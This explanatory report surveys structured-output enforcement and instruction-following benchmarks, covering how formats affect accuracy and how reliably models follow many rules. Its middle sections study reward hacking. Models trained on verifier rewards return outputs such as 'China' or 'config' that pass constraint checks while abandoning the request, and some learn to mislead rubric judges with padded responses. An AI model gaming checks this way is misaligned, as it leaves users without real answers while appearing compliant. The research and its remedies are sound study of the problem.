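OpenAI's low figures come almost entirely from schemas its service rejected. It accepted only 9% of the largest schemas, but its output complied with every one it accepted. Open-source engines accepted more schemas but sometimes failed to enforce them or timed out.

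Geng and colleagues also ran the open-source engines on an official test suite with 45 categories of schema features. XGrammar rarely rejected a schema, but in 38 categories it allowed at least one output that the schema forbids. Guidance allowed a forbidden output in only one category, but in 25 categories it failed to compile at least one schema. Developers can notice a rejected schema more easily than a forbidden output that the engine lets through.

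Enforcing a format can speed up generation. The Guidance engine took 6 to 9 milliseconds per token, about half the time of unconstrained generation, because it skips the model whenever the grammar leaves only one option. The Outlines engine took 30 to 47 milliseconds per token, plus several seconds to compile each schema. These results date from January 2025, and the engines may have improved since.

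Providers' current documentation still lists many restrictions. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* rules out recursive schemas, which are needed for structures that can nest to any depth. It also rules out minimum and maximum values for numbers and limits on string length. A schema can require a list to have at least one item, but not at least ten. A developer who wants exactly ten sleep tips could define ten required fields instead. Requests can include at most 20 strict tools and 24 optional parameters, and schema compilation stops after 180 seconds.

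When a schema contains an unsupported limit, most of Anthropic's software libraries move it into the field's description, and some then check the response against the original schema. The model has to follow such a limit without the help of constrained decoding. Databricks' *Structured outputs* likewise says that its service does not enforce limits on the size of lists and objects, and warns that deeply nested schemas lower the quality of the output.

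Anthropic warns that output may not fit even a supported schema if Claude refuses the request or reaches the token limit, and that values from a fixed list may come back with different capitalization. A program that requires an exact match would reject such an answer. The same restrictions apply to strict mode for tools, which stopped the model from inventing fields in Ronacher's tests.

### The dispute over accuracy

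Developers have long suspected that requiring JSON makes models reason less well. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Let Me Speak Freely?* with five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B. They compared free text with three ways of getting a format: asking for it in the prompt, using a provider's JSON mode, and having the model answer freely and then convert its answer to the format.

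On reasoning tasks, stricter formats generally lowered accuracy. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 76.0% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K in free text and 74.7% when told to use JSON, but only 49.3% when the prompt also specified the fields. Blocked tokens cannot explain this drop, because the format was requested only in the prompt. Converting a free-text answer to the required format afterward barely lowered accuracy, and JSON mode sometimes improved accuracy on classification tasks, where it limited the possible answers.

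Part of the loss came from the order of the fields. In a task that asks for the last letters of several names, GPT-3.5 Turbo's JSON mode always put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not inform the answer. This can still happen by accident because Anthropic's service writes required fields before optional ones. An optional explanation would follow a required answer even if the schema lists the explanation first.

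Will Kurt, who works at dottxt and so has an interest in the outcome, objected in *Say What You Mean* that the prompts were not comparable. The prompt for one JSON condition told Llama 3 8B to "use the tool" without describing a tool, a schema or even JSON. Kurt rewrote the prompt with a worked example and ran it with and without enforcement. Enforcement raised accuracy on the last-letter task from 73% to 77%, or six questions out of 150. When Geng and colleagues used Kurt's prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, enforcing the format with Guidance raised accuracy by three to four points on this task and two others.

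These results address a different question from the one Tam and colleagues asked. They suggest that enforcing JSON does no harm once the prompt has asked for it, but they are weaker evidence on whether asking for it does harm. Later tests were also inconclusive. Tam and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini with an enforced schema lost 2.9 points on GSM8K but gained 3.0 on the last-letter task. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs*, Castillo found that Gemini scored 97% in free text and 86% with a schema on a task that involves tracking shuffled objects.

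### The Format Tax

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the accuracy lost by asking for a format from the accuracy lost by enforcing it. They gave ten models competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, and asked for answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. Each model also answered in free text. The table shows the average change in accuracy relative to free text, in percentage points, without extended reasoning.

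| Model | Accuracy in free text | Format requested | Requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9 | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8 | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
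| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

For the six models with public weights, listed first in the table, requesting the format in the prompt without enforcing it was enough to cause most of the loss. In a comparison with matched prompts, the request lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and enforcement lowered them by another 1.6. Better sampling methods such as ASAp could recover at most the 1.6 points lost to enforcement.

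Lee and colleagues' scoring helps explain why they found a small loss from enforcement where Kurt found a small gain. When an output had broken syntax, they extracted the answer in other ways, so a model could get full credit despite a missing bracket. Enforcement raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, but the scoring gave no extra points for this. In a real application where a program rejects broken JSON, enforcement would make many more answers usable.

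Lee and colleagues blame the loss on having to reason and format in the same text. Formatted responses were usually shorter than free ones, and answers changed from right to wrong most often when the format made a response much shorter or longer. This is a correlation, and some of these changes would probably happen between any two attempts at the same question.

Stronger evidence comes from tests in which the models first answered freely and then converted the answer to the required format in a second call. Accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell significantly in two. Letting a model reason at length before its formatted answer helped in 43 comparisons but hurt in 11. Adding a schema or examples to the prompt did not close the accuracy gap. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) propose a similar method that takes less computation, in which the model reasons freely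 until it writes a trigger token and the decoder enforces the format only from there.

The study also had models write prose in LaTeX, which lowered quality even when the judge saw the text without its markup. Qwen3-32B scored 6.8 points lower when it wrote directly in LaTeX, but only 0.5 points lower when it converted a finished draft. Extended reasoning did not solve this, perhaps because the model still has to write the prose in the required format.

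The three newer closed models did no worse on average when asked for a format, and they did better on the logic puzzles. All three are small, inexpensive versions, so the result doesn't directly cover the flagship models, although there is no obvious reason for those to do worse. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether training on structured output or general improvement explains the difference. The tasks required only simple formats, mostly with one field for the reasoning and one for the answer.

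### How much the model still has to do

Enforcement can fail with a less familiar format, as it did for GPT-5.4 nano. The model's accuracy in mathematics was slightly higher with enforced JSON than in free text, but 59 points lower with enforced XML. Asking for XML without enforcing it lowered accuracy by only 3 points. Under enforced XML, the model often filled the answer field with a placeholder, such as a promise to solve the problem by algebra, instead of solving it. The older GPT-5 nano did not have this problem with the same prompt. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model on enforced JSON and that this training did not carry over to other grammars.

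The model also needs information about what the format is for. Lee and colleagues left out the condition that enforced the format without describing it in the prompt, because it produced incoherent text. The mask only removes options. If the model has no indication that a priority should follow the second tilde, its probabilities for 1, 2 and 3 are weak evidence of which tip matters most. The grammar also allows the model to put all its advice between the first pair of tildes.

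In specialized languages, valid syntax does not guarantee a correct output. In the tests of 18 such languages described earlier, only about 37% of the outputs with valid syntax did what the task required. If enforcement made every output valid and the newly valid ones were correct equally often, the overall share of correct outputs would roughly triple, to the same 37%. The gain would probably be smaller, because outputs with syntax errors are likely to have more errors elsewhere too.

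Weaker models have more to gain from constrained generation. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* reports that a constraint well matched to the task helped Gemma 2 2B more than Qwen2.5 32B. A stronger model makes fewer syntax errors for the constraint to prevent.

A user with a newly invented format may not need to enforce it directly. OpenAI's models were the only commercial ones with which Lee and colleagues could use grammars other than JSON. But a developer can enforce JSON, which the model was trained on, and have a short program convert the output to the new format, adding any tildes or brackets. This works for any format that a program can build from ordinary data, but not for one that constrains the writing itself, such as a story in which each sentence starts with the last word of the one before.

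## Meeting the constraint without answering the request

A decoder can guarantee valid JSON and a verifier can count the numbers in a response, but neither checks whether the response answers the request. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from DeepSeek V4 Pro. When the model was given an IFBench request without its constraint, it wrote a full explanation that scored 9.33 out of 10 for response quality, which measures how well a response does the task, apart from the constraint. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The quality score fell to 2.00, but the response passed the verifier and so counted as a complete success.

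The quality scores are averages from three judge models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each judge receives the request without the constraint and rates the response for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity.

When Yoon and colleagues compared frontier models this way, those with higher constraint satisfaction tended to have lower response quality. All the models handled the requests well without the constraint, so the lower quality wasn't due to a weaker ability to answer them. Adding the constraint lowered quality for every model, and most for those with the highest constraint satisfaction. IFBench leaderboards usually report only constraint satisfaction, so a model can rank higher by satisfying the constraint at the expense of the answer.

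### What the verifier's reward leaves out

Yoon and colleagues explain the problem with Bayes' rule. The best response y to a request x with a constraint c is the one with the highest probability given both, and

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) · p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The denominator is the same for every response, so the best response maximizes

log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x)

The first term is the probability that the response meets the constraint, which a verifier in effect sets to 1 or 0. The second is the probability of the response as an answer to the request alone. Responses that pass the verifier all have the same first term, so they differ only in the second. An explanation that contains five numbers is a far more likely answer to a question than a row of digits, but a verifier's reward depends only on the first term, so both responses earn the same reward.

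The usual KL penalty for drifting from the starting copy could in principle protect the quality of the answer, but Yoon and colleagues give it a weight of only 0.001 in their main runs. When they raised the weight to 0.05 for Qwen3-1.7B, quality stayed at its original 3.98, but constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.2% to 23.0%. The penalty also limits the changes that would help the model meet constraints.

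Training on the verifier's reward alone can therefore lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Yoon and colleagues tested this with the IF-RLVR recipe in five settings: Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with and without reasoning, and the Tülu 3 DPO model. Training raised average constraint satisfaction on IFBench from 26.98% to 44.93% but lowered average response quality from 4.51 to 2.96. The gain in satisfaction and the loss of quality were largest for constraints on words, where responses also became much shorter.

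*LIFT* reports the same pattern in a separate experiment. As Qwen2.5-7B trained on IFTrain, the median length of its answers fell from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 steps and 18 after 390, while the reward reached its maximum. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word used more than four times. The model answered only "China" and received the full reward.

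The public OLMo 3 models fit this account too. In all three pairs that Yoon and colleagues compared, the model satisfied constraints better after RLVR than after DPO, but its responses were of lower quality. RLVR also included other tasks, so the constraint rewards may not be the only cause. Training on constraints can also worsen responses to prompts without them. Wei and colleagues found that models trained only on constraints began to answer mathematics problems directly instead of step by step, and solved fewer of them even with repeated attempts.

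### Rewarding quality as well

Pyatkin and colleagues noticed the problem in their own models. Given a mathematics problem about a flower shop, along with a minimum of 972 words and several required keywords, one model just repeated the keywords in bold. They proposed adding a score from a reward model, a model trained to predict which responses people prefer. With V for the verifier's reward and S for the reward model's score, the combined reward is

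| Condition | Reward |
|---|---|
| V above 0, S above 7 | V + 1 |
| V above 0, S at most 7 | V − 0.5 |
| V at most 0 | V |

The threshold of 7 is roughly the reward model's average score. A response that meets no constraint gets no bonus, however good it is. The next table shows the effect on the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 DPO model. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge model rates a model's answers to ordinary requests above a reference model's.

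| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Verifier's reward only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Verifier and reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The combined reward prevented most of the loss on AlpacaEval 2. Pyatkin and colleagues describe the resulting instruction-following scores as slightly lower, but the gain on IFBench shrank from 19.1 points to 4.5. Shorter training may explain part of the difference, since they report the combined version after 1,100 steps and their other runs may have been longer.

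Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDECORATOR*, object that mixing rewards improves one ability at the expense of the other without removing the cause. In their method, a response earns the reward only if it passes the verifier and a judge model finds that it fulfills the user's intent. To measure hacking, they wrote trap instructions that invite a shortcut, such as asking for a blog post title in double angle brackets, like `<<title>>`. A model takes the shortcut if it copies the placeholder instead of writing a title. The intent check lowered the rate of such shortcuts from 14.53% to 7.60%. The traps detect only shortcuts that the researchers anticipated, so the true rates could be higher.

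Models can also fool judges. *AdvancedIF* (2025) describes training with a judge that checks responses against a rubric, a list of written criteria. Without extra criteria to prevent it, the model learned to mislead the judge with overlong responses and irrelevant additions. Developers still use judges. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training on single-turn constraints with both verifiers and judges.

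### CALIF

Yoon and colleagues' own remedy, CALIF, needs neither a reward model nor a judge. It estimates the missing term, log p(y | x), with the frozen copy of the starting model that the KL penalty already requires. The copy sees the request without the constraint, and the software averages the log-probability it gives to each token of the response:

ℓ(y) = (1/|y|) · Σ log π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

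where |y| is the number of tokens. An average of −1.50 corresponds to a typical token probability of 22%, and an average of −5.91 to 0.3%.

Simply rewarding a high ℓ doesn't work, because repetitive text is very predictable and so scores high. Training Qwen3-1.7B this way increased its average response from 485 tokens to 1,677. The responses were full of repeated phrases, and their quality fell below that of the model trained on the verifier's reward alone.

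CALIF therefore rewards likelihood only within a range. Before training, the starting model writes one response to the request with the constraint and one without it. Their average log-likelihoods under the request alone, ℓ₀ and ℓ₁, set the limits. With r for the share of constraints met, the reward is

| Average log-likelihood | Likely problem | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Below ℓ₀ | Answers the request worse than before training | r |
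| From ℓ₀ to ℓ₁ | None | r + 0.1 if r is above 0 |
| Above ℓ₁ | Predictable, repetitive text | 0 |

If ℓ₀ is higher than ℓ₁, there is no range and no bonus. Even a bonus of 0.1 can matter, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. If all eight responses to a prompt pass and four of them get the bonus, those four have an advantage of 1 and the others −1. The bonus therefore has the most influence once the model can already meet the constraint.

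The next table compares versions of the method on Qwen3-1.7B.

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Average log-likelihood | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Verifier only | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Verifier plus likelihood | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without lower limit | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
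| CALIF without upper limit | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

Both limits are needed to preserve quality. Without the lower limit, the model again wrote very short responses, and without the upper limit, its responses became longer and worse.

Across the five settings, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 26.98% to 34.64% and left quality almost unchanged, at 4.59 compared with 4.51. This gain in satisfaction was less than half of the gain from the verifier's reward alone. Some of the difference would have come from responses like "China", but these averages don't show how much.

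CALIF also did better on AdvancedIF, FollowBench and ComplexBench, three tests that use judges and rubrics. It improved on the starting models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on the verifier's reward alone did so in 14. The comparisons aren't independent, because several measures come from the same responses, and some differences are tiny. Still, the verifier-only models beat CALIF in four comparisons, all on ComplexBench's format constraints, which most resemble the training constraints.

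Rewarding the Tülu 3 model with scores from a 30-billion-parameter judge, rather than with likelihood as CALIF does, gave higher quality (5.43 versus 5.23) but lower constraint satisfaction (26.9% versus 29.8%). The judge-trained model had an advantage on quality because training and testing used the same scoring prompt. CALIF's main practical benefit is that it doesn't require running a second large model throughout training.

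### Constraints that must cost quality

Sometimes the constraint itself causes the drop in quality. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice. Even an excellent cook would have to leave out useful detail, because "mascarpone" and "the" could each appear only once. A judge that isn't given the constraint compares the result with an ordinary recipe and marks it down for lacking depth, even if nobody could have done better.

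Some of IFBench's templates make such a loss almost certain. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reuses most of these templates and identifies six that allow only the output they specify. One requires the model to choose from a list of options without any explanation. A judge that expects a full answer will rate a correct reply of "b)" poorly. The hand check of IFBench's prompts should have removed cases where a model couldn't follow both the request and the constraint, but a constraint can still make the best possible response worse.

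The objection doesn't explain DeepSeek's answer, because an explanation can easily contain exactly five numbers. It also can't explain much of the damage from training. Yoon and colleagues looked separately at prompts where the model had met the constraint both before and after training on the verifier's reward. Quality on these prompts fell by 1.26 points on average, although the untrained model had met the same constraints with better answers. For example, when asked to explain a piece of code without repeating any word more than five times, the untrained Qwen model wrote a good explanation that passed, while the trained model answered only "config".

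On prompts where the model met the constraint only after training, quality fell by 2.05 points. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, since meeting a constraint can lower quality and the earlier response didn't meet it. With CALIF, the drop on such prompts was 0.28 points. But CALIF's models passed fewer prompts, perhaps mostly those where the constraint had little effect on quality, so the difference between 2.05 and 0.28 isn't a reliable measure of avoidable loss.

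*On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the objection by using constraints that a correct answer already meets. The researchers collected problems in mathematics, code and question answering that a model had solved, and derived five constraints from its solution to each, such as its length, its method or words it contained. They then gave the model the problem again with these constraints added. Since the first solution was correct and met the constraints, the constraints didn't make the task impossible or require a worse answer.

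The models nevertheless failed some problems they had solved before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best of the 21 models, again solving 91.4% of those problems on average, while GPT-4.1 mini solved 76.3% overall and only 50.8% of the coding problems. In a separate experiment, answers to mathematics problems had to include certain keywords. Eight models met over 94% of these constraints on average but solved only 84% of the problems.

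Only part of this loss comes from the constraints. When Qi and colleagues reworded the mathematics problems to be longer but added no constraints, six models failed an average of about 5% of the problems they had previously solved. With constraints, the same models failed about 11%. So roughly half of the loss might have occurred with any change to the prompt. Some of the remaining failures were minor, such as a missing unit after a correct calculation.

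### Scoring the content and the constraints together

Another way to avoid the objection is to tell the model what the answer must contain and score the response on that too. *LIFT* adds content requirements, such as "discuss the origins of the Ice Hockey World Championships", to constraints on language, keywords or emojis. The judge then checks for the required content instead of comparing the response with an unconstrained ideal.

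On this test, the strongest models met nearly all the content requirements. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the second-highest overall score of 17 models, at 0.87 out of 1, so its answer about five numbers doesn't mean that it generally abandons the request under a constraint. Unlike the other test, though, *LIFT* states the required content explicitly, and most of its constraints leave room for a full document.

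The scoring in *LIFT* is easier to hack than the paper suggests. *LIFT* states that a response that meets every formatting constraint without meaningful content scores close to zero. But under its formula, 90% of the score on documents with an outline is the share of other constraints met, which include language, keyword and emoji constraints as well as content requirements. If half of these constraints concern content, a response that ignores all the content requirements but meets everything else would score around 0.5.

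The content requirements seemed to prevent the worst hacking during training. When Qwen2.5-7B trained on *LIFT*'s own data, its median answer stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and no checked response under 30 words earned a high reward. After 180 steps, its AdvancedIF score had risen by 0.9 points, whereas training on IFTrain lowered it by 1.8. These differences are small, and the model gained only 0.8 points on IFBench, compared with 16.0 from IFTrain. Developers who want a model to meet IFBench's constraints would still need to train it on similar ones.

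Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, deliberately keep constraint satisfaction separate from success at the task. In their test, MOSAIC, models write marketing emails, product reviews, help-page entries and internal memos, with up to 20 constraints per prompt. MOSAIC has no overall score for how well the model wrote the email or memo.

A few of its 21 constraints come close, however. One requires the text to address the audience's main question, which all seven models did at least 99% of the time. Another requires correct product features, which every model gave at least 92% of the time. GPT-4o mini scored both, and about half the maximum score was enough to pass, so a mediocre email could easily qualify. The results suggest that models seldom abandon the task under ordinary business constraints, such as short sentences or a given tone, but they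 don't show how much better the emails would have been without those constraints.

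## From constraint scores to reliable instruction-following

Suppose a company is choosing a model for its support chatbot. The chatbot has a dozen rules, such as answering in at most 80 words, never quoting a price and staying polite to rude customers. A model that scores 96% on IFEval looks like a safe choice, but IFEval uses single prompts with one to three constraints that a program can check. To conclude from the score that the model will follow the company's rules, the company has to accept four premises:

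1. Success with a constraint survives small changes in its wording or value.
2. The model can meet many constraints at once.
3. It keeps meeting them over a long conversation.
4. It follows constraints that no program can check about as well as those that a program can.

Even these premises would not cover rules unlike any the model has practiced.

### Small changes in wording and value

Dong and colleagues tested how models handle cousin prompts, which have nearly the same intent but differ slightly in wording, values or added conditions. In a pilot, they took 48 IFEval prompts about length and varied the relation ("at least", "at most" or "around") and the number (every multiple of ten from 50 to 800), which made 10,944 prompts. Qwen3-8B's success changed sharply between neighboring numbers. Changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could make many responses fail, even though any response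 that meets the first limit also meets the second.

They then built IFEval++, which adds nine cousin prompts to each of IFEval's 541 prompts. Three reword the original. Three add a compatible constraint as a distractor, which the verifier ignores. The other three change the constraint's value or, if the constraint has no value, the task. For the blog post about sleep, one cousin changes "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words", and another keeps the 400-word minimum but also asks for a blank line between paragraphs.

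The study's measure, reliable@k, gives credit only if the model passes all k prompts in a group:

reliable@k = 1 if pass(y₁) + pass(y₂) + … + pass(yₖ) = k, and 0 otherwise

Here pass(y) is 1 if the response meets the constraints being scored and 0 if it doesn't. A model's score is the average over all 541 groups. With k = 1 and only the original prompts, the score equals ordinary accuracy. The table shows four of the 46 models.

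| Model | IFEval | reliable@10 | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9 | 78.4 | 18.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1 | 71.0 | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 84.3 | 61.6 | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0 | 22.2 | 61.8% |

The score for passing all ten prompts in a group will be lower than the single-prompt score unless a model is perfect or fails every prompt in any group where it fails one. If GPT-5 passed each prompt with probability 0.959 and its failures were independent, it would pass all ten in 0.959¹⁰, or 66%, of groups. It actually did so in 78.4%, which suggests that its failures cluster in certain groups. A company can therefore expect a prompt that works to be more likely than average to work when reworded, and one that fails to be more likely than average to fail again.

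Cousin prompts can also be harder than the originals. "Around 450 words" is stricter than "at least 400", and a distractor gives the model more to do. Rewording leaves the requirement unchanged, so it tests the premise most cleanly. Rewording alone can cause failures, but added conditions cause more. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rewordings in 90.4% of groups, compared with 88.7% for changed values or tasks and 86.5% for distractors.

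IFEval accuracy doesn't fully predict this kind of reliability. Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th of 26 open models on IFEval but seventh on reliable@10. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same developer. The newest OpenAI model in the study was GPT-5, from 2025, so current models may well exceed 78.4%.

### Many constraints at once

If a model follows each of 12 rules 95% of the time and its failures are independent, it follows all 12 in 54% of its answers. It could also get worse at each rule as the list grows.

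*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* measured both effects with 15 models and prompts that had 1 to 12 constraints, all checked by programs. Averaged over the models, the share of constraints met with k constraints in the prompt was about

72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

so each additional constraint lowered the share by about 8% of its previous value. At eight constraints, models met 40.7% of them on average but met all eight in only 5.7% of responses. GPT-5.5 did best, and its rate of complete success fell below half at seven constraints. Claude Opus 4.7 fell below half at six, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer.

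Performance varied widely around these averages. If every model had met each constraint independently 40.7% of the time, about one response in 1,300 would have met all eight. The actual rate was about one in 18, so most of the successes must come from stronger models or easier combinations.

Compliance also fell more for some constraints than for others. Models always produced the required number of paragraphs when that was the only constraint, but did so only 40% of the time across all prompts. The rate of avoiding a forbidden word fell only from 98% to 90%. A model has to keep track of paragraphs until the end of the response, whereas it can avoid a word by making the same simple choice each time.

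Part of the decline came from the test's settings. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from tenth place to second when its token limit was raised from 4,096 to 16,384, and a larger token budget moved DeepSeek V4 Pro's threshold from three constraints to five. For GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro, about half of the failures on prompts that could be satisfied were refusals. A refusal is still a failure for the user, but it doesn't show that the model tried and failed to follow the constraints.

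Models do much better on keyword tests. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, which asks for a business report containing up to 500 given words. The best of 20 models included 68% of the words when given all 500. Models also favored instructions near the start of the list.

The company Arize reran the test in 2026 and reported in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* that current models included all 500 words, so the test needed a much longer word list. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at around 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 missed about half at 5,000. GPT-5.5 still included 99% at 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000.

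With very long lists, models also failed in new ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output budget on reasoning and returned little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and wrote that the request was impractical. Claude's safety filter blocked some requests because harmless words formed suspicious combinations.

GPT-5.5 can include 99% of 5,000 keywords in a report but can't reliably meet seven constraints, partly because of how the two are scored. A report with 99% of the keywords still lacks 50 of them and would fail an all-or-nothing test. Keywords also barely interfere with each other, since nothing the model adds later can undo a keyword already in the report. But a sentence added to fit in a keyword can break a word limit, a sentence count and an alphabetical order at once.

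Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, concludes that very long instruction files are now practical, but concedes that keywords are only a proxy for other instructions. The result supports the claim that models can follow long checklists of separate items, but it is weak evidence about a dozen rules that all apply to the same 80-word answer.

Spreading constraints over separate parts of a document also seems to help. In *LIFT*, where constraints usually apply to single sections, GPT-5.5's score on long documents fell only from 0.98 with few constraints to 0.91 with the most. GPT-5 nano's score fell from 0.67 to 0.47. These scores include partial credit, so GPT-5.5 may still have broken at least one constraint in many documents.

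### Long conversations

A chatbot usually gets its rules once and has to follow them for the rest of the conversation. Xu and colleagues placed one to three IFBench constraints in conversations with 4 to 10 user messages and scored only the last response. Conversation length made no detectable difference, and models met constraints from the first message as often as recent ones. The number of constraints mattered far more, with models passing an average of 33.4% of tasks with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three.

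This doesn't rule out that conversation itself lowers scores, because the test has no single-message version. Seven open models scored about half as high on it as on IFBench, which uses the same constraints. The difference could come from the conversation, the larger number of constraints or a different mix of them.

Accuracy does decline in much longer conversations. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each. They extracted 1,446 constraints from real chats, such as writing without pronouns, and removed those that models meet by default or that judges can't agree on. A judge model checked every response against all the constraints in force. The table shows how much accuracy fell between the first and last turns, both on average across all 11 models and for the best one.

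| How the user gives the constraints | Average drop | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One at the start | 26% | up to 12% |
| Three at the start | 38% | 25% |
| Up to three, one at a time | 63% | 40% |
| Random additions and replacements | 27% | up to 12% |

The 63% drop overstates the effect of conversation length, because those conversations start with one constraint and end with three. But once all three applied, models did worse than when they were given all three at the start. A user who adds rules one by one may therefore get better results by starting over with the full list.

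When a new constraint replaced the old one, accuracy returned to its first-turn level, then often fell faster than before. Conversation length can't be the whole problem, since models could still follow a new instruction late in a conversation. Repeating the constraints from time to time might help, although Canaverde and colleagues replaced them instead of repeating them.

The two studies' results may differ for reasons besides conversation length. In Xu and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 had written the earlier replies. In SEQUOR, each model continued from its own replies, so a model that broke a rule early could copy that mistake in later replies. SEQUOR also tested no flagship models. Its results are a warning about long conversations, but the decline may not be the same size elsewhere.

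Asking a model to repeat its rules is not a good test of whether it still follows them. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) compared models at several points in conversations of up to 12 turns and found that a model can recall a standing rule correctly and still break it. Models retained facts better than formats and logical rules, and retention varied greatly between models.

### Constraints that need a judge

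A short program can't check whether an answer to a rude customer is polite, so tests of such constraints usually have a judge model check the response against a rubric. For *AdvancedIF*, human experts wrote 1,645 prompts and a rubric for each. They kept only prompts on which a model had failed, so the test is harder than ordinary use. A response passes only if it meets every criterion.

The test separates instructions in a single message from those carried over from earlier messages and those in the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives before the user's first message). The table shows the percentage of responses that passed, with reasoning turned on.

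| Model | Single message | Earlier messages | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.9 | 73.9 | 72.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4 | 73.3 | 67.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75.9 | 61.8 | 53.8 |
| Average criteria per rubric | 7.4 | 6.1 | 9.8 |

A chatbot's rules normally go in the system prompt, where all three models did worst, partly because the rubrics were longer. If failures were independent, GPT-5's scores would mean that it met each criterion about 98% of the time for instructions in a single message, 95% for those in earlier messages and 97% for those in system prompts. By this rough measure, instructions from earlier messages were the hardest for GPT-5 to follow.

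*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) uses even longer rubrics, with 10 to 40 criteria for each of 75 professional tasks, such as scheduling or editing a document. Some criteria are implicit. For example, a user who writes fluent Spanish and asks for help improving it does not want a list of beginner's vocabulary, even though such a list fits the literal request.

In June 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first, meeting every criterion on 40.4% of tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 38.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 34.9%. With only 75 tasks, these differences could easily be due to chance. The scores are also lower than the rate at which models meet individual criteria. The average task has about 21 criteria, so a model that met each one 96% of the time, with independent failures, would pass only about 42% of tasks. Mehta and colleagues work at Surge AI, which also provided the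 experts for *AdvancedIF* and so has an interest in showing that expert rubrics are useful.

The scores also depend on the judge. Xu and colleagues included a second set of tasks with rubrics and had three models judge the same responses. Changing the judge moved a model's score by 7.1 points on average but barely changed the ranking. Any two judges agreed on 94 to 96% of criteria, but each judge passed about 90% of them, so much of that agreement would have occurred by chance. A company can use such a test to compare models, but a score of 40.4% doesn't mean that 40.4% of its own tasks will succeed.

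In Xu and colleagues' results, the 14 models ranked similarly on program-checked and judged constraints, with a correlation of 0.92. But they met 90.6% of the judged rubric criteria and only 37.5% of the program-checked constraints, most likely because the latter came from IFBench and were unusually difficult. A model's score on one kind of constraint therefore usually indicates how it compares with other models on the other kind, but not how often it will succeed.

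### Rules that developers write

*The Instruction Gap* (Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed, 2026), a study of business chatbots, comes closer to the company's situation. It tested 13 models on 600 real business queries, giving them relevant documents and the rules for one of five roles, such as IT support agent. The rules covered tone, format, permitted topics and procedures. A judge model counted the violations.

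GPT-5 had the fewest violations, with 660, and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the most, with 1,330. Even GPT-5 averaged about 1.1 violations per query. These counts don't show what share of the rules each model followed, because a longer list of rules offers more chances for a violation. Claude Sonnet 4 placed third with 731 violations, but it was also the judge, so its result deserves some caution. The authors work at Yellow.ai, a chatbot company, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

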